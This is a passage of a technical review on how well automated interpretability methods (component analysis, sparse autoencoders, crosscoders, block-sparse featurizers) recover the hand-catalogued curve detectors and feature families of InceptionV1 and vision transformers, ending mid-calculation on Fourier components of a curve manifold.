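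The comparison would be fairly easy to make. One could prune InceptionV1 separately for each of the ten curve neurons, count how many of the remaining kernels come from the line and edge detectors named in *Curve Circuits*, and show drawn curves to the pruned networks. Photographs alone would be a weaker test, because a curve neuron doesn't activate on most of them, and a high correlation could hide errors on the few strong responses that matter.

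More recent projects have other targets. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) extends the pruning approach to each output category of AlexNet. Żukowska et al. trace connections in vision transformers, which process images with attention heads and small fully connected networks instead of convolutions. They remove the object of interest from an image, fill the hole with plausible background, and run the network on both versions. A circuit passes if the network still behaves correctly when only the circuit's connections carry the signal from the original image. These connections join whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, so such a circuit can't single out an individual curve detector.

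## Searching for directions instead of single neurons

Most of the methods described so far treat each neuron as one candidate detector, so they can't find a detector that is spread over several neurons. Searching for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, can find these detectors, but it needs a rule for choosing a few directions out of infinitely many. Researchers have tried several rules on InceptionV1, and in the early layers they could compare the results with the hand-made catalogue.

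### Component analysis

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, asked whether standard statistical methods could find the properties that people had found by hand. They searched for tuning dimensions, a term from neuroscience for a property of the stimulus that accounts for much of the variation in a group of neurons. A tuning dimension differs from a detector in that several detectors can vary along it. The ten curve detectors of mixed3b, for example, differ in orientation.

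The program ran a million random ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the activation vector at one position in each. The position was chosen at random because always using the centre would have favoured whatever photographers tend to put there. Dey and colleagues then applied several methods to these vectors, including principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA).

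PCA looks for the direction $v$ of length one along which the activation vectors vary most. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the neurons' responses, this direction maximises $v^{\top}Cv$. The next component has the highest variance among all directions perpendicular to $v$, and so on. ICA instead assumes that each activation vector is a mixture of sources that vary independently:

$$h=\sum_i s_i\,a_i .$$

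Here $s_i$ is the strength of source $i$ and $a_i$ is its direction. Mixing independent sources produces a distribution closer to a bell curve, so ICA looks for readings whose distributions are as far from one as possible. The directions $a_i$ don't have to be perpendicular.

A small example shows why that matters. Suppose two independent sources of equal variance contribute along $a_1=(1,\,0)$ and $a_2=(0.6,\,0.8)$. The principal components then point along

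$$a_1+a_2=(1.6,\ 0.8)\qquad\text{and}\qquad a_1-a_2=(0.4,\,-0.8).$$

These two directions are perpendicular, as PCA requires, but each mixes both sources equally. ICA can recover $a_1$ and $a_2$ unless both sources are Gaussian.

To find out what a component represents, Dey and colleagues took 32 evenly spaced points between its lowest and highest observed values. They turned each point back into an activation vector and synthesised an image that reproduced the vector's direction at every position. A person looked along the row of images for a property that changed steadily. In conv2d0, for example, the images for one independent component showed vertical edges of increasing frequency, and those for another showed dark-to-light edges turning into light-to-dark ones.

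They first tried this on 28 artificial Gabor filters, the same number as in conv2d0, which varied only in frequency, angle and phase. (Phase determines which side of an edge is dark.) ICA found all three properties, while PCA missed angle, possibly because its components must be perpendicular. Two other methods, non-negative matrix factorisation and locally linear embedding, found none of them.

For InceptionV1, Dey and colleagues used the catalogue to predict seven properties: the frequency, angle and phase of the Gabor filters, and four colour contrasts. They looked for these in conv2d0 and conv2d1, using 16 components per layer. ICA found all seven in both layers. PCA missed green/red contrast in both layers and Gabor frequency in conv2d0.

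The two methods were more similar than these scores might suggest, because both searched the same 16-dimensional part of each layer and differed only in their choice of axes. The scikit-learn version of ICA, which Dey and colleagues used, first reduces the data to its leading principal components and then looks for better axes within that space.

The scores also depend on the judgment of Dey and colleagues, who assessed the matches themselves. They warn of confirmation bias, since people more readily notice a change they expect, and they included the images in an appendix so that readers could check. But they had also used the same expectations to compare versions of their method, so the test was not fully separate from the development. With 16 rows of images and seven properties to look for, a generous viewer has many chances to find a match. Showing people the same kind of images for random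 directions as well, without telling them which directions were random, would have given a useful baseline.

The comparison counts only matches, not whether the remaining components show anything recognisable. If each property had taken up exactly one component, nine of the 16 would be left over. Dey and colleagues stopped at conv2d1, partly because interpreting one component takes about two minutes and each later layer has at least 192 neurons. They also had no clear predictions for those layers.

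The paper has changed a lot since then. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares principal components with single neurons in AlexNet, using a user study and two measures of completeness. In the study, 22 people saw two versions of each row of images, one in order and one shuffled, and were asked which had a coherent transition. In every layer, people did better on average with principal components than with neurons. This is a fairer test than having researchers look for properties they expect, but it measures coherence rather than recovery, because a viewer can see that a row changes smoothly without being able to name the property.

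One measure of completeness is how much of a layer's variance a set of directions explains. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 principal components explain 80% of the variance, while 2,782 neurons are needed to explain the same share. By definition, no other set of perpendicular directions of the same size explains more variance than the principal components, but the size of the gap shows how strongly the neurons' responses are correlated. The other measure is how much accuracy the network loses when directions are removed. Principal components aren't guaranteed to do better on this measure, but in most layers, removing the components with the highest variance reduced accuracy more than removing the neurons with the highest variance.

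Explained variance is a poor guide to rare detectors, though. A detector that responds with strength 1 at a fraction $p$ of positions and 0 elsewhere has variance $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for a detector that fires half the time and 0.0099, about 25 times less, for one that fires 1% of the time. PCA would rank the rare detector far down the list even if later layers depend on it. PCA and ordinary ICA also return at most as many directions as there are neurons, so they can't find all of a layer's detectors if superposition has packed in more detectors than neurons.

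### How a sparse autoencoder chooses directions

Sparse autoencoders avoid that limit by learning more directions than the layer has neurons and using only a few of them for each activation vector. The autoencoder approximates a vector $h$ as

$$\hat h=b+\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i ,\qquad f_i(h)=\max(0,\ e_i\cdot h+c_i),$$

where $d_i$ is a learned direction and $f_i(h)$ is how active it is. Researchers usually call these directions features. The vectors $e_i$ and $d_i$ can differ, so the direction used to detect a feature need not be the one used to rebuild it. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce

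$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(h)\,\lVert d_i\rVert .$$

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the vector, and the second penalizes activity. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, training could shrink the penalty by making every direction very long and every activation very small.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has learned three directions of length one, along $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and the diagonal between them. Rebuilding the vector $(1,1)$ from the first two directions incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. Using the diagonal alone, with activity 1.41, incurs only $1.41\lambda$, so the penalty favours the diagonal. For the vector $(1,0)$, it favours using the first direction alone. A set of perpendicular components could include at most two directions in this layer.

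The penalty has a side effect. If one direction of length one fits a vector of size $a$ exactly, the loss is $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is lowest at

$$f=a-\frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

The autoencoder therefore reports slightly less activity than is there, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the shortfall worse.

### Sparse autoencoders on the catalogued layers

Gorton trained one autoencoder for each of the five layers in the hand-made catalogue. The table gives the settings. The number of directions is calculated from the size of each layer or branch.

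| Layer | Neurons covered | Directions per neuron | Directions | Penalty $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | all 64 | 2 | 128 | 0.0000001 |
| conv2d1 | all 64 | 4 | 256 | 0.000005 |
| conv2d2 | all 192 | 4 | 768 | 0.000005 |
| mixed3a | 128, in the 3×3 branch | 8 | 1,024 | 0.0000035 |
| mixed3b | 96, in the 5×5 branch | 8 | 768 | 0.0000035 |

In the last two layers, the autoencoders covered only one branch each. Gorton did this to save computing power, and considered it reasonable because features probably sit in the branch whose patch size suits them best. But it limited which features the method could find. The nine mixed3a neurons that distinguish black-and-white from colour are all in the 5×5 branch, which that layer's autoencoder was not trained on.

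The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, and training ran through them about 500 times, for a total of five billion activation vectors. Most positions in a photograph show background and produce little activity. To avoid spending effort on them, Gorton made the chance of choosing a position proportional to the size of its activation. If $p(h)$ is how often a vector occurs naturally, the autoencoder sees it with frequency

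$$p'(h)\propto p(h)\,\lVert h\rVert ,$$

so a position with ten times the activity of another turns up ten times as often in the training data.

This suits the curve detectors, whose strong responses are rare. It resembles the weighting by activation that Cammarata and colleagues used to estimate how much of a curve neuron's output came from curves. But it also puts less training pressure on the autoencoder to model weak activity accurately, so the autoencoder might miss a detector that only ever responds weakly. Measuring how often a direction fires on ordinary photographs also requires an unweighted sample.

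Some of the resulting directions were easier to interpret than the neurons that contribute to them. Olah and colleagues could not categorise neuron 44 of conv2d1. The autoencoder broke it down into directions for brightness gradients at several angles, for colour contrast and for complex Gabor patterns. One of these directions, 196, responds quite consistently to a brightness gradient across its whole range of activation. In mixed3b, neuron 376 responds to boundaries, preferably with fur on one side. The autoencoder appears to split this neuron into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same angle.

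These examples make the catalogue harder to use as an answer key. If a program returns only the general boundary detector, its result is arguably cleaner than the catalogue entry, but a strict comparison with neuron 376 would count that result as an imperfect match.

The curve detectors allow a better test because Gorton could measure how both the neurons and the learned directions responded to the same drawn curves, at a range of orientations and radii. Some directions responded almost exactly like known curve neurons. Radial tuning curves showed that others filled several gaps between the orientations the neurons respond to. The autoencoder was trained only on photographs, so the drawings were an independent check on what it had learned.

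That is good evidence of recovery, but Gorton plots a subset of the new curve directions and doesn't say how many of the ten known neurons had a close match. A person also had to pick the curve directions out of the 768 that the autoencoder learned, since they don't come sorted into families. Some researchers argue that autoencoders split what is really one continuous curve family.

The double-curve neuron 3b:359 shows how the results depend on the penalty. Gorton suspected that the double-curve direction left over after the split resulted from a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties to test this. As the penalty rose, the highest activation of the double-curve direction fell, while those of the two single-curve directions rose.

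A larger penalty normally lowers all activations, as the formula for $f$ shows, so the rise in the single-curve directions' activations needs another explanation. Most likely, these directions now represent curves that the double-curve direction represented before. If both curves often appeared in the same patch, one combined direction would incur a smaller penalty than two single ones, as in the two-neuron example, and a larger penalty should favour it. The result therefore suggests that the two curves seldom appear together, which is also when superposition does little harm.

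This result still covers only one neuron and three autoencoders, and autoencoders can learn different directions from one training run to the next. Gorton describes the paper as a very early report and the findings as examples. The paper explicitly does not try to defend systematically the impression that they reflect a general trend. Showing how typical they are would require rating a random sample of directions alongside a random sample of neurons.

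### An error in a widely used copy of InceptionV1

Gorton also found a problem that could affect other comparisons with the catalogue. Olah and colleagues had studied InceptionV1 in TensorFlow, while Lucent, a feature visualisation library, has a version converted to PyTorch. Gorton checked this version against the original and found that the conversion had slightly changed the local response normalisation. This step scales down a neuron's response when the neurons next to it in the layer's numbering respond strongly. The small changes significantly altered the network's behaviour, so Gorton corrected them and submitted the fix to Lucent.

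InceptionV1 normalises responses in this way after conv2d0 and again after conv2d2, so an error there affects every later layer. The two versions can have identical stored weights but different activations. A program run on an uncorrected copy could therefore miss a curve detector or find an extra one.

Dey and colleagues used Lucent for their visualisations in 2020. If they also used its copy of InceptionV1, the error could have affected their results for conv2d1, but not those for conv2d0. Comparing both versions' activations on the same photographs, layer by layer, exposed the error, and this check is easy to repeat before starting any search.

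### Where detectors sit within a layer

Gorton trained the autoencoder only on the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, relying on the finding by Voss and colleagues that all of the layer's curve-related neurons are in that branch. A direction can combine neurons from all four branches, but an autoencoder trained on one branch can't find curve directions that include neurons from the others. The hand-made list can't rule out such directions either, because it covers only individual neurons, each of which belongs to a single branch.

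*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* trains on whole layers instead, and cites Gorton for the observation that superposition across branches is significant. It continues the search in mixed4a to mixed4e, which the catalogue doesn't cover. Its autoencoders have no penalty term. They keep the $k$ largest values and set the rest to zero,

$$f(h)=\mathrm{TopK}\big(E\,(h-b)+c\big),$$

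with $k=32$ and 16 directions for every neuron in the layer. The rows of the matrix $E$ are the vectors $e_i$. Fixing the number of active directions removes the need to tune $\lambda$, and nothing in the loss pushes the surviving activations down. The study chose this design mainly to reduce the number of dead directions, which almost never become active and so waste space in the autoencoder. It also ties the two sets of weights together, so that each direction both detects and rebuilds the same feature.

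The training data favoured strong activity even more than Gorton's did. From each photograph, the program took the ten positions with the largest activation vectors. These layers have 14×14 positions, so the autoencoder was trained on only the most active 5% of each image. Gorton's weighting occasionally included weakly active positions, but this rule excludes them.

The 5×5 branches of these layers also specialise. In mixed4a, the features concentrated in that branch respond to complex geometric shapes, as Voss and colleagues had suspected. In mixed4b and mixed4c, many respond to animals in a particular position or facing a particular way, and in mixed4d and mixed4e they are more often specific to a species. Colour features in mixed4d are largely in the 1×1 branch, which makes sense because recognising a colour doesn't require looking at neighbouring positions.

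How strong the specialisation is depends on how one measures it. The study describes one mixed4c feature for animals as specialised because the 5×5 branch accounts for around 40% of its "total norm". That branch has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons. Let $v_B$ be the part of a direction $v$ that lies in the branch. If $v$ were spread perfectly evenly over the layer, then

$$\frac{\lVert v_B\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}=\frac{64}{512}=12.5\%,\qquad \frac{\lVert v_B\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}=\sqrt{0.125}\approx 35\%.$$

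If the 40% refers to squared lengths, the concentration is about three times what an even spread would produce, but if it refers to plain lengths, the concentration is hardly more than that of an even spread. The same doubt applies to the animal features of mixed4d, which mostly score between 40% and 60%.

The study also traces connections between features in successive layers. Features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b lead to one for animal faces in mixed4c, and from there to features for white fluffy dogs and dogs' legs in mixed4d. The study presents these as examples of a trend, not a full taxonomy. These layers have no hand-made list of features to check against, so the examples can't count as recovery of known features, however convincing they are.

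### Splitting a single polysemantic neuron

An autoencoder breaks down a whole layer at once. Someone who only wants to understand one confusing neuron can instead try to group the images that activate it. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) did this for Inception V3, a later relative of InceptionV1, in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*.

They used 130 photographs from each ImageNet class and studied a 2,048-neuron layer near the end of the network. For each photograph, the program averaged every neuron's activation map into one number, giving a vector of 2,048 values. It then took the 100 photographs that most activated the chosen neuron and grouped them by the distances between their vectors. It started with each photograph in its own group and merged the closest groups until the remaining ones were farther apart than a chosen threshold. Next, it sorted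 the photographs again into the same number of groups with k-means, which assigns each photograph to the nearest group average, and removed outliers and groups with fewer than five photographs. Finally, it scaled each remaining group's average vector to length one and used it as a new direction.

Neuron 35 responds to apples and to sports scenes, and the method found one direction for each. Three photographs dominated by a net-like pattern also formed a group, but it was too small to keep. In all, the program discarded 48 of the 100 photographs. Removing outliers makes the directions cleaner, but it can also remove evidence of a rare third meaning, which is already easy to overlook in a polysemantic neuron.

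The number of meanings this method finds for a neuron also depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses. Neuron 1, which responds to underwater scenes, splits into general underwater scenes and scuba divers at the standard threshold but stays whole at a higher one. O'Mahony and colleagues regard the threshold as a way to control how fine the distinctions are.

Eight people, three of them experts in the field, tested the directions by looking for the odd one out among images for a direction. They were right every time. But the odd image came from another direction split off from the same starting point, so the task could be as easy as spotting a football pitch among apples. Participants also agreed with the suggested labels 97% of the time. The concepts came from the first eight neurons in the layer, which guards against hand-picking, but the test was small and measured only coherence.

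A more basic difficulty is that an activation vector reflects everything in the picture. Suppose that a neuron takes input from a fur detector and a detector for maze-like lines, each with weight 1, and ignores a sky detector. Three photographs might produce these responses:

| Photograph | Fur | Lines | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog outdoors | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Dog indoors | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Maze outdoors | 0 | 5 | 8 |

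The two dogs are 8 apart, while the outdoor dog and the maze are about 7.1 apart. Clustering by activity would group the outdoor dog with the maze because both have sky, even though the sky has no effect on the neuron.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, avoid this by clustering what each earlier neuron contributes to the target. For an earlier neuron $i$ with response $a_i$ and a target neuron $k$, the contribution is

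$$R_i=a_i\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i}.$$

When the target is active and simply adds up weighted inputs, each earlier neuron's contribution is its weight times its response. In the example, the contributions for the two dogs become identical, at (5, 0, 0), while those for the maze are (0, 5, 0). The assumption is that a polysemantic neuron is a point where several circuits meet, so different meanings should arrive through different earlier neurons. Hamblin and colleagues found such a pattern when they pruned AlexNet separately for terriers and metal cylinders.

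Dreyer and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each neuron in the next-to-last layer of three ResNets and divided them into two groups by contribution. Each group defines a "virtual neuron", and a new image belongs to the one its contributions most resemble. One neuron's images split into hairy dogs and mazes, and another's into lipsticks and boars. To score the groups, they used CLIP to measure how similar the image crops were within and between groups. Clustering by contribution separated the groups better than clustering by activity, and nearly as well as clustering the crops with DINOv2, a separate vision model. They didn't test this with people, and they acknowledge assuming that CLIP's distances approximate human judgement well.

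Dividing every neuron into two also splits neurons that have one meaning. Some of the example neurons respond consistently to lines or coral, so a second virtual neuron adds nothing. *DUNE* (2026) uses a clustering method that doesn't need the number of groups in advance. It first scales the contribution vectors to the same length, so the groups depend on which earlier neurons were involved rather than how strongly they responded.

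These experiments used late layers of other networks, so the method would need changes for the early layers of InceptionV1. For instance, averaging contributions over a whole photograph would work poorly for the double-curve neuron, because a clock contains both of the curves it responds to. The method would have to use the contributions at the exact position where the neuron fired. If the two curves reach the neuron through different line detectors in mixed3a, they should then form separate groups. This would be a useful check on Gorton's result because it doesn't use an autoencoder.

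### Curve detectors in a vision transformer

If curve detectors are useful to any network that recognises objects, a search for directions should also find them in networks built very differently from InceptionV1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports such a search in vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and keep a vector for each one. Every layer reads this vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it. The search used TopK autoencoders trained on the residual stream of each layer in three models: a transformer trained to classify images, CLIP and DINOv2.

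The study tested how typical its interpretable directions are, which Gorton's paper had not attempted. For each layer, raters saw 640 visualisations drawn at random from learned directions and ordinary neurons. They rated each as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which kind it was. Both the study's own raters and 16 people from outside the field found the directions significantly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. Scores were lower in the middle layers, where some directions seem to represent things like the gap between two objects. Researchers also described about 6,600 directions by hand, 200 per layer, and cross-checked one another's descriptions.

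These include curve detectors. In the second layer of the classifier, individual directions respond to curves at a specific angle, and their radial tuning curves together cover the full circle. Nobody had catalogued this network, so there was no existing list to check the results against. The expectation of finding curve detectors came from InceptionV1, and the study tested it with the same kind of measurement. The result is evidence that the curve family recurs in a different architecture.

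Unlike convolutional neurons, directions in the transformer's early layers are tied to the grid of patches. One corner detector fires when a corner fits inside a single patch, but not when the same corner falls across several. A convolutional network applies each filter across the image in much smaller steps, so its neurons are less sensitive to such shifts. A drawn curve might therefore activate a transformer's curve detector in one place but not a few pixels away, so tuning curves for transformers should be measured at several positions.

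The transformer also has position detectors, which are directions that respond to a particular row, column or patch regardless of what appears there. A transformer receives information about each patch's position, whereas a convolutional neuron applies the same weights everywhere and gets little information about position except from the edges of the image. The study identified position detectors automatically by averaging each direction's activity at every position over many images. Together, the detectors cover the whole image. In deeper layers their responses become more diffuse, and some contribute to directions with more complex meanings, such as one that responds to the left side of an object.

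The study then traced how a detector for upper arcs in the fourth layer arises, using a gradient-based estimate of how much each earlier direction affects it. Colour-contrast directions in the first layer feed a line detector in the second, which feeds a simpler curve detector in the third. The line and simple curve detectors then combine into the upper-arc detector. This sequence matches the one that Cammarata and colleagues had traced by hand in InceptionV1, where lines also combine into curves.

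The match is in the kinds of detectors involved and their order. To keep the calculation manageable, the study averages each direction's activity over all the patches in an image, which removes the spatial arrangement. The study can therefore show that a line detector contributes to an arc detector, but not that the lines have to follow the path of the arc. This explains how a network computes a curve less completely than the handmade circuit in *Curve Circuits* does.

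For whole-class predictions, the study also compared circuits made of learned directions with circuits made of neurons. It measured how much of the network's preference for the correct class remains when only the circuit is active, averaged over circuits of different sizes. In the classifier, circuits of directions preserved 94% of that preference, and circuits of neurons preserved 61%. This supports using directions as the units of explanation, since fewer of them are needed to explain the network's behavior. It doesn't show whether a particular direction, such as the upper-arc detector, divides the curve family correctly.

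## Recovering a whole family as one object

A sparse autoencoder doesn't sort its directions into families. If thirty of the directions it finds in mixed3b respond to curves, a person has to notice that they detect the same thing at different angles. The branch a direction is concentrated in gives a partial clue. When Gorton trained an autoencoder on all four branches of mixed3b, the directions concentrated in the 5×5 branch were disproportionately curve detectors. But that branch also contains boundary detectors, and a direction's branch doesn't show how it is related to other curve directions.

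The number of curve directions is also somewhat arbitrary. Suppose that a curve at angle $\theta$ produces the activity $(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$, so that turning the curve moves the activity around a circle. An autoencoder that can afford only one active direction at a time has to approximate each point on the circle by its nearest direction. With $N$ evenly spaced directions, the nearest is at most $180/N$ degrees away, and the share of the signal it misses is at most

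$$\sin^2\!\left(\frac{180^\circ}{N}\right).$$

This is 9.5% for 10 directions, 2.4% for 20 and 0.6% for 40. More directions always help a little, so the number of curve detectors an autoencoder finds depends on its size and sparsity setting as well as on the network.

### How members of a family are related

People had already described the missing links by hand. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treat the responses of the ten curve neurons as a list. Rotating the image by a tenth of a full circle has roughly the same effect as moving every response one place along the list. They call this equivariance, and acknowledge that some families are missing rotated copies.

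They also found relations other than rotation. Circle detectors come in different sizes, usually in different layers, and many colour detectors come in different hues. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirror-image pairs become more common. Families also differ in how far one must turn the image before the pattern repeats. Some repeat after 180 degrees, and detectors for hatched textures repeat after 90.

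To check that they weren't imagining these families, Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 and forced half its neurons to have 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was terrible because they didn't tune it, but it still learned counterparts of mixed3b's detectors for curves, boundaries, divots (sharp curves that stick out) and fur that parts in one direction. This is decent evidence that the families are more than convenient categories, and it suggests that a program could find families by looking for the same relations.

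### Group crosscoders

A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that rebuilds several sets of activations from one list of features. Its inventors used it to match features across layers or across models. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) used it to match features across rotated and reflected copies of the same photograph.

The program makes 16 rotations of each photograph, 22.5 degrees apart, and 16 more of its mirror image. It runs all 32 copies through InceptionV1 and picks ten positions in mixed3b, favouring those with strong activity. The positions all lie within a circle, to avoid effects at the edges of the image, and the program follows each one to where it ends up in every copy. The crosscoder receives only the activation vector $h$ from the original photograph and has to predict the vectors for all 32 copies:

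$$f_i(h)=\max(0,\ e_i\cdot h+c_i),\qquad \hat h_g=b_g+\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_{i,g}.$$

Here $g$ runs over the 32 transformations. Feature $i$ has one vector $e_i$ for detecting it, as in an ordinary autoencoder, but 32 vectors $d_{i,g}$, each of which predicts how the layer will respond when the pattern is rotated or reflected according to $g$. Since mixed3b has 480 neurons, these 32 vectors contain 15,360 numbers for each feature.

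This longer description makes it possible to compare features without regard to their angle. Rotating a feature just moves its 32 vectors around in a fixed order, so the program can try all the rotations and reflections and keep the best match:

$$S_{ij}=\max_{g}\ \cos\big(d_i,\ g(d_j)\big),$$

where $d_i$ is the full description of feature $i$ and $g(d_j)$ is the rearranged description of feature $j$.

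In a layer with a single neuron and only four rotations, one curve feature might have the description $(5,1,0,1)$, meaning that the neuron responds strongly to the original and hardly at all to the other rotations. A feature for the opposite curve would have the description $(0,1,5,1)$. The ordinary cosine similarity of the two is 2/27, or about 0.07, which makes them look unrelated. Shifting the second description by two places turns it into the first, and the similarity becomes 1.

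### Comparing the clusters with the hand-made families

Gorton mapped the features by applying UMAP to these similarities, first in four dimensions and then in two. The features form distinct clusters that, according to the paper, largely correspond to the families proposed by hand for this layer. Some clusters also have an internal order. One, labelled "divots and corners", runs from angular to curved shapes. A similar map of an ordinary autoencoder's directions shows structure within the curve family, but the boundaries between families are much less clear.

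This is probably the closest any of these methods has come to recovering the catalogue's families in mixed3b, but the evidence is a picture that one person judged by eye. The paper gives no agreement score and doesn't count how many families have their own cluster or how many features are in the wrong cluster. UMAP can also exaggerate the gaps between groups.

Another problem with the autoencoder comparison is that the two maps use different similarity scores. The crosscoder's map uses the best match over all rotations and reflections, while the autoencoder's uses ordinary cosine similarity, so the clearer clusters could come from the score alone. An appendix describes how to apply the same idea to an ordinary autoencoder, by recording each feature's responses to every transformed copy of many photographs, but leaves out the results. According to the appendix, the main advantage of crosscoders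 over this approach is that they do the heavy computation during training. Comparing the two maps using the same score would show whether crosscoders also give better families.

The program can also find which transformations leave a feature unchanged, without using a map, by comparing the 32 vectors in that feature's description. For curve features, the vectors match again only after a full turn, but for a line feature, number 295, they match after half a turn, as expected, because a line looks the same upside down. Nobody labeled the line features for the program, so this automatically measures a property that people had previously judged by looking.

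Someone still has to choose the transformations. A crosscoder trained on rotations and reflections can't link a red detector to a green one, or a small circle detector to a large one. Gorton suggests adding changes of hue and scale, but some families combine several changes at once. For example, Olah and colleagues found that moving both hues of a colour-contrast detector halfway around the colour wheel is equivalent to rotating the detector by 180 degrees. Allowing more transformations also makes the families broader. With reflections included, an S-shape and its mirror image count as the same thing, although no rotation turns one into the other.

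### Blocks of directions

A group crosscoder still learns separate features for separate angles and links them afterwards. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) instead try to learn the whole family as one feature. Their block-sparse featurizer replaces each direction of an autoencoder with a block, a small set of directions that switch on and off together. The weighted combinations of these directions form a subspace, such as a plane if there are two.

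The paper introduces three versions. The one used for curves represents block $j$ by a matrix $D_j$, whose $b$ rows are perpendicular directions of length one. For an activation vector $h$, the program calculates

$$z_j=\gamma\,D_j h,\qquad \lVert z_j\rVert=\sqrt{z_{j1}^2+\dots+z_{jb}^2},\qquad \hat h=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }k} D_j^{\top}z_j .$$

The list $z_j$ contains the $b$ readings of the block, and $\gamma$ is a single learned scale. The program keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms $\lVert z_j\rVert$, sets the others to zero, and rebuilds the vector from the remaining blocks. Training adjusts the blocks to minimize the error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$. The norm indicates how strongly a feature is present, and the readings inside the block indicate which version of it is present.

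Suppose a layer has four neurons and $\gamma = 1$. Block A consists of the directions for neurons 1 and 2, block B consists of those for neurons 3 and 4, and only one block can be active. For $h=(3,4,1,2)$, the readings are $(3,4)$ in block A and $(1,2)$ in block B. Their norms are 5 and 2.24, so A is active and the rebuilt vector is $(3,4,0,0)$. If the curve turns and the activity changes to $(5,0,1,2)$, the norm of A is still 5, so A stays active and only the angle within it changes, from 53 degrees to 0.

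An autoencoder with the same four directions and one active slot would represent the first vector with neuron 2 and the second with neuron 1, so the two curves would look like different features. With two active slots, it could rebuild $(3,4,0,0)$ just as well, but as two features with nothing to show that they belong together.

The individual directions inside a block have no meaning on their own, because rotating them within the subspace and adjusting the readings to match gives the same norms and the same rebuilt vector. Fel and colleagues therefore describe a block by the principal components of what it contributes. They also keep negative readings, because setting them to zero would cut the subspace down to a wedge. *Structuring Sparsity* and its sequels depend on the block switching on or off as a whole. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in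 Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a block whose readings could switch on separately would reduce to single-direction features.

### How well blocks work elsewhere

Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data built from 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and spheres. Each data point was the sum of four features. They then measured how much of a feature's variance its best-matching block could reconstruct. The three versions of the method scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the ceiling of 0.99. An autoencoder scored 0.53, even though it could use as many directions as each feature needed. Because the data fit the method's assumption exactly, the test shows that blocks can find such structure when it exists, but not how common it is in real networks.

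The test on real activations used DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, and compared how many bits each method needed to describe its activity. Blocks save bits because there are fewer choices to specify. If two of 100 three-direction blocks are active, specifying which two takes $\log_2\binom{100}{2}$, or 12.3 bits. Specifying any six of the 300 directions would take $\log_2\binom{300}{6}$, or 39.8 bits. Larger blocks have more readings to record, which eventually cancels the saving.

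The shortest descriptions came from blocks of two to four directions. Blocks with room for 16 directions effectively used about three on average. Fel and colleagues warn that the exact optimum is uncertain, since block sizes near it do almost equally well. These results come from the last layer of a different network, so they make blocks reasonable to try on mixed3b but don't show that its features have several dimensions.

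### One block for every curve

For the curve test, Fel and colleagues trained the method on InceptionV1 with blocks of 16 directions. They don't name the layer. As in the 2020 study, they drew curves at orientations all around the circle. Each neuron and each autoencoder direction responded to a narrow range of orientations, but one block was active at every orientation.

As the drawn curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution $m(\theta)$ traces a loop, which the paper calls the curve manifold. A manifold is a smooth shape, such as a loop or the surface of a sphere, inside a space that may have many more dimensions. The loop lies inside the block, which is flat.

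A Fourier series breaks the path down into components that repeat at different rates:

$$m(\theta)=\bar m+\sum_{\omega\ge1}\big(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta+b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big).$$

The component with $\omega=1$ repeats after a full turn, the one with $\omega=2$ after 180 degrees, and the one with $\omega=3$ after 120 degrees. Each component's share of the variance is $\lVert a_\omega\rVert^2+\lVert b_\omega\rVert^2$ divided by the sum of this quantity over all $\omega$. The first three components account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% in total.

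Any closed path has a Fourier series, so Fel and colleagues checked in an appendix whether the second and third components could be artefacts. They replaced the block's input with two artificial signals. One contained only the first component, and the other also contained random noise with the same variance as the higher components it replaced. The table's last row comes from a calculation explained below, and the other rows come from the appendix.

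| Signal | $\omega=1$ | $\omega=2$ | $\omega=3$ | $\omega=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw response to curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| The block's contribution | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First component only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First component plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Idealised family of separate detectors | 46% | 31% | 16% | 5% |

The measured second and third components are 470 and 314 times as large as with noise. The raw response has even larger second and third components, so the block did not create them. The choice to stop at three is subjective, because the fourth component, at 7.2%, is also far above the noise.

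But neither artificial signal tests the obvious alternative, a family of separate detectors with ordinary tuning curves. Suppose every detector has a tuning curve of the same shape, $r$, centred on its own preferred angle. Moving a tuning curve around the circle doesn't change its variance at each $\omega$, so the whole family must have the same shares of variance as a single detector, however many members it has and however they are spaced.

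For example, let each response fall in a straight line from its peak to zero at 50 degrees on either side. The variance at $\omega$ is then proportional to

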